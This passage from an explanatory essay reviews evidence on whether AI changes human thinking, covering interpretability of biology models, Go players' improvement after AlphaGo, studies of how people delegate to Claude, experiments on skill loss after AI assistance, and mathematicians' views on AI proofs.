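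In *LAMBDA* (2026), Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine and elsewhere then tested that feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations and about 0.79 for the best existing detection program.

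One feature came impressively close to matching a classifier trained to find prophages, even though Evo 2 was trained without prophage labels. But biologists who want to find prophages already have a better tool. The same study did find possible new prophages by running many DNA models over the genomes. Reviewers examined 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were missing from the reference list, and judged 22 of them likely to be prophages. These came from the models' predictions, so finding them didn't require looking inside a model.

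### The model or the world?

The clearest warning comes from models trained on the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov made atlases of two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, and found that their features captured which genes tend to be active together and which belong to the same biological process, but showed little about which genes control which. Cells use proteins called transcription factors to switch genes on and off, so a model that had learned which genes each one controls should respond to a change in a transcription factor with changes specific to those genes. According to *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), that happened for only 6.2 percent of the transcription factors tested.

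Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. Then B and C will usually be active together, and a model can predict one from the other without any information about A. A feature that groups B with C describes the data correctly, but a biologist who concluded that B controls C would be wrong. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) raises this as a general objection to using interpretability for discovery, because interpretability methods interpret "the model, not the world." Similarly, the review *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that a model can predict which parts of a protein touch without representing the physical forces that fold it.

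Such models can still be useful as microscopes despite this objection, because biologists often start from things that occur together and then run experiments to find out why. But a feature is at most the start of a discovery, and there can be far too many features to follow up. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports 29,864 links between biological processes that share few or no genes in reference databases, and offers them as hypotheses. These are about 80 percent of all the links it could label. A laboratory could test only a handful, and the high proportion could mean either that the databases are very incomplete or that many of the links are wrong.

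Researchers used Geneformer, a cell model, to simulate deleting genes and identify possible targets for treating cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. *AI for Biologists* reports that experiments later supported those targets. This is the strongest biological result of the group, although simulating a deletion is closer to running an experiment on the model than to reading what it has learned.

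### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

Byrnes had chosen the cause of Alzheimer's as an example of what a microscope should be able to reveal. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes progress toward a smaller goal, detecting the disease from blood. It follows Hubinger's method more closely than the chess study did because it starts with a predictive model, whereas the chess study examined AlphaZero, which learned by choosing actions and earning rewards.

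The company Prima Mente trained a model, Pleiades, on human DNA and on methylation, chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the company used the model's representations of these fragments to train a classifier for Alzheimer's on 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The classifier worked well, but nobody knew what it was relying on, though earlier research pointed to methylation.

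Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumors, but Goodfire found no systematic use of it for Alzheimer's.

The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that uses only fragment lengths in particular parts of the genome and doesn't need Pleiades. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would rank them correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Simple classifiers based on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 55 and 54 percent. A classifier that combined all three kinds of measurement scored 84 percent.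 It did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting general damage to the nervous system.

With 25 people, these figures are imprecise. The plausible range is 56 to 95 percent for fragment length and 29 to 79 percent for methylation, so the two overlap considerably. Fragment length might also differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as how the samples were collected. Goodfire acknowledges that its method reveals what drives the model's prediction, which could be biology or an artifact of the data. It describes the work as a way to decide which hypotheses to test experimentally first, and says that tests on larger groups of patients are under way.

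## Has AI changed how people think, or taken over the thinking?

Most people who use AI never look inside a model. They ask a question or assign a task, then read the result. Carter and Nielsen would have called much of this cognitive outsourcing, as opposed to changing how people think. Their essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* gives one example of outsourcing as asking a computer for the best move on a Go board. Yet professional Go players have had such answers for about a decade, and there is good evidence that they now play better than they used to, even without help.

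### Learning from AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, who said its moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Other superhuman programs came out over the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how human play changed afterward, using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

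A superhuman program called KataGo judged every move:

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

A Go player's move scores 97 if it would win 52 percent of the time and KataGo's choice would win 55 percent. The average score changed fairly little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Professionals don't consult a program during a game, so they found the better moves themselves.

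Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their records. Over the decades this move had tended to come later, as more openings had already been played, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier. Before AlphaGo, a new move scored about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one by the same player at the same stage of the game. Afterward, the difference was about 0.1.

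Shin and colleagues checked whether memorizing the programs' moves could explain all this. They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players' replies had also improved when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would be no use.

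To test whether players' new moves were copied from programs, the researchers had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the records, as if they had been played just before AlphaGo. If players had been copying, many of their moves should no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

These tests don't rule out every kind of copying. A player might have memorized another program's move or picked up a pattern useful in many positions. But using a pattern in positions one has never seen is a large part of learning Go. The study compares play before and after AlphaGo without a control group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement. Still, it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden improvement in professional play.

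Unlike the chess grandmasters, whose puzzles came from a search inside AlphaZero, Go players mostly had only moves and estimated chances of winning, and had to work out the reasons themselves. The study can't show whether they now think about the board in new ways or just judge it more accurately. But experts could evidently learn from answers without explanations, at least when they had to compete without the machine.

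### Who does the thinking in a chat?

Few people who use a chatbot for a task will have to do the same task without it next week. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide work with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. A model labeled each conversation, and the Stanford researchers received only the totals.

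To separate delegating a task from working through it together, the model placed each conversation on a scale with five levels:

| Level | What the model had to judge | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI handles the task entirely on its own | Delegation |
| 2 | The AI needs minimal human input | Delegation |
| 3 | The AI and the person are equal partners | Collaboration |
| 4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task | Collaboration, led by the person |
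| 5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Collaboration, under the person's control |

Level 4 accounted for 72 percent of conversations, and the two levels of delegation for 18.2 percent. People delegated most often when they wanted a slide deck (58.7 percent) or a document in a different format (53.3 percent), and seldom delegated when they wanted personal medical guidance (4.9 percent).

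The medical figure suggests a problem with the scale. If someone describes a rash, answers a few questions and receives a likely diagnosis, the conversation could easily count as led by the person because the model needed their input, even if the model did all the medical reasoning. The 72 percent is therefore better evidence of who supplied the information and direction than of who did the thinking.

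Shao and colleagues found that users most often reworked the AI's output substantially. They did so in 46 percent of conversations about trivial tasks and 60 percent of those about consequential ones, such as a delicate email to a client. They used the output unchanged in 21 percent of the trivial cases and 13 percent of those with the highest stakes. In about a fifth of the highest-stakes conversations, they mainly asked for explanations or more detail.

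Claude also taught something in 67 percent of the conversations in which the user seemed to be trying to learn, or about 47 percent of all conversations. This was common everywhere, but users in countries that scored higher on an index of governments' readiness for AI were more likely to ask for explanations and less likely to accept the output as it was. The labels don't show whether anyone remembered what Claude taught them.

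They are also hard to check. The researchers tested each question on ten public conversations. The model at first agreed with their labels 56 percent of the time, and they revised the wording until it agreed on all ten. They then tried the questions on 10,000 more public conversations, but only to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. In its account of the project, Anthropic (2026) says that some questions that worked well on public conversations gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

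Chat is also where one would expect people to stay most involved. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compares chat and its office agent Cowork with Claude Code, an agent that can work for hours by itself. The typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

This report defines automation differently from the Stanford study. It counts a conversation as automated if the user just gives an order, such as "translate this document," or keeps adjusting the result, for example by asking for a more casual email. The Stanford scale might count the second kind as led by the person, so percentages from the two can't be compared directly.

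People who rely on agents may not have time to learn from them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even nontechnical employees would have needed half the week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case because it is an AI company with strong reasons to use agents heavily, but other companies may come to resemble it.

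In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 people, 68 percent said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But Anthropic points out that people can lose a skill while believing they are learning.

### What people can do when the assistant is gone

Researchers can test this directly by taking the assistant away, as psychologists did with the abacus. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve 12 fraction problems. About half the people could use a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and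 skipped 11 percent.

This first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they used a short test beforehand instead. The gap shrank to six points (71 percent against 77 percent), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse and gave up more often after losing the assistant.

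In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the 77 percent for people who never had an assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. A small group who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. They had worked alone, just like the people without an assistant, so people who turn down help probably differ in some other way, such as motivation.

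The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterward. The experiments show that people who had help benefited less from a short practice session, but provide little evidence about the effects of years of use.

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, lasted longer and varied the assistant. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), it involved roughly 1,000 high-school students, and those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without it, then 17 percent worse on an exam they took unaided. A third version of the lessons used a scaffolded tutor, designed to support students as they work instead of simply giving answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this tutor largely prevented the harm, while Liu and colleagues more cautiously call the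 result a partial improvement.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes an experiment in which AI came a little closer to helping people think in new ways, which takes much more than avoiding harm. Buçinca and colleagues had an AI system recommend physical exercises and explain its choices. People got better at choosing by themselves when the explanation compared the recommendation with an alternative than when it only justified the recommendation. Go programs allow a similar comparison, because they can estimate the chance of winning after the player's own move as well as after the move the program prefers.

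Experts can also get worse. The same paper cites a study of colonoscopies at several medical centers. In these procedures, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before the centers introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. Like the Go study, this one compares results before and after AI, and other things may also have changed. If AI was responsible, the results might be opposite because the two groups used it differently. The doctors had AI pointing things out while they worked, whereas the Go players studied with a program and then played without one.

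### Is conversation a tool for thought?

A chat window seems to offer none of the new objects and operations that Carter and Nielsen hoped for. Whatever the subject, the user types messages and reads replies, as in any familiar written conversation.

But Nielsen counted language as a technology for thinking, and conversation is a flexible way to use it. A person can ask for a simpler explanation, an objection or an example from cooking, even if no designer anticipated the request. The font tool could help only with fonts, and only in ways someone could demonstrate with examples.

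There is some evidence that people think this way in practice. Before sending feedback on drafts of *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Mohseni asked ChatGPT to evaluate the feedback. ChatGPT's criticism led Mohseni to propose another argument, which based part of the paper's case for human direction of science on collective self-determination. Mohseni developed and decided on the argument, but might not have thought of it without the criticism.

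Disagreement seems to help more generally. About half of the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied ran into difficulty, often because the user was vague and the model guessed wrong. When users responded by challenging the model's reasoning, 81.5 percent of the conversations ended productively, such as with a clearer request or a better understanding. (A model made this judgment too.) People often find out what they mean when someone misunderstands them, and a chatbot's wrong guess can evidently have the same effect.

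Scientists use conversation with AI both to develop their own ideas and to hand over some of the thinking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When looking for a direction, scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, which hands over some of the most creative work in science. When working on a particular research question, they typically brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. This is more like talking to a colleague, although on average scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after only about a third of their requests.

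Chatbots can teach people representations that are new to them, so the objection that conversation provides no new representations is only partly right. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to read Feynman diagrams gains a new way of thinking, even though the diagrams are not new to physics. If even a modest share of the teaching in Claude's conversations has this effect, chatbots may have changed the thinking of far more people than any of the Distill interfaces did.

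Carter and Nielsen's more ambitious hope was for representations that nobody had before, and conversational AI has done much less toward that. A chatbot can now build an interactive diagram or a small app on request, which removes much of the labor of making such tools. But someone still has to think of what the diagram should show, just as Feynman had to think of his diagrams before they were easy to draw.

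### When machines can prove the theorem

Mathematics is the hardest case, because AI now solves famous open problems. Outsourcing to AI works extremely well for anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous open problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

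Mathematicians held this view long before AI could compete with them. In 1994, William Thurston remarked that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who helped write the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, likewise calls expanding human understanding the field's primary goal. A solution used to be a good sign of understanding because a person usually had to develop new ideas to find one, but a machine may now find one without any person having had those ideas.

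Mathematicians could still learn the ideas afterward, as Go players did. They have the advantage that a proof, unlike a Go move, includes reasons, but every line of a proof can be correct without making the main idea clear. Go players can also study thousands of a program's moves and try them in the next game, whereas a single difficult proof may take months to absorb. Any improvement among mathematicians will be harder to measure, because they have no equivalent of KataGo to score their ideas before and after.

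Smaller uses of AI may do as much for understanding as the famous proofs. Collas notes that mathematicians already use AI to investigate hypotheses and produce examples. Working through examples is one of the main ways people develop a feeling for a problem, and AI lets them get more examples and choose which to look at next.

The Next Web reports that Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading text that AI has written. In the longer statement that the University of Edinburgh quotes, he compares ideas to children, who need years to grow. Avoiding AI protects the slow work he values, but he may miss whatever a machine's proof could teach him. Lee Sedol, by contrast, said that losing to AlphaGo made him realize he had to study Go more.

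Carter and Nielsen argue that changing how people think remains valuable even if machines surpass people. Their argument suits mathematicians who are motivated by understanding, but it offers less to those with other motives. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and worries that his field is in jeopardy. Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, and a faster machine could take that away even if it explained every proof clearly.

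The argument also doesn't settle who should pay. Research mathematics has few spectators, unlike professional Go, which has tournaments and fans who want to watch people play. A university that valued its mathematicians mainly for their theorems might see less reason to employ them. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) introduces a talk from July's International Congress of Mathematicians, in which Tao said the field needs to start asking what its goals and values are.
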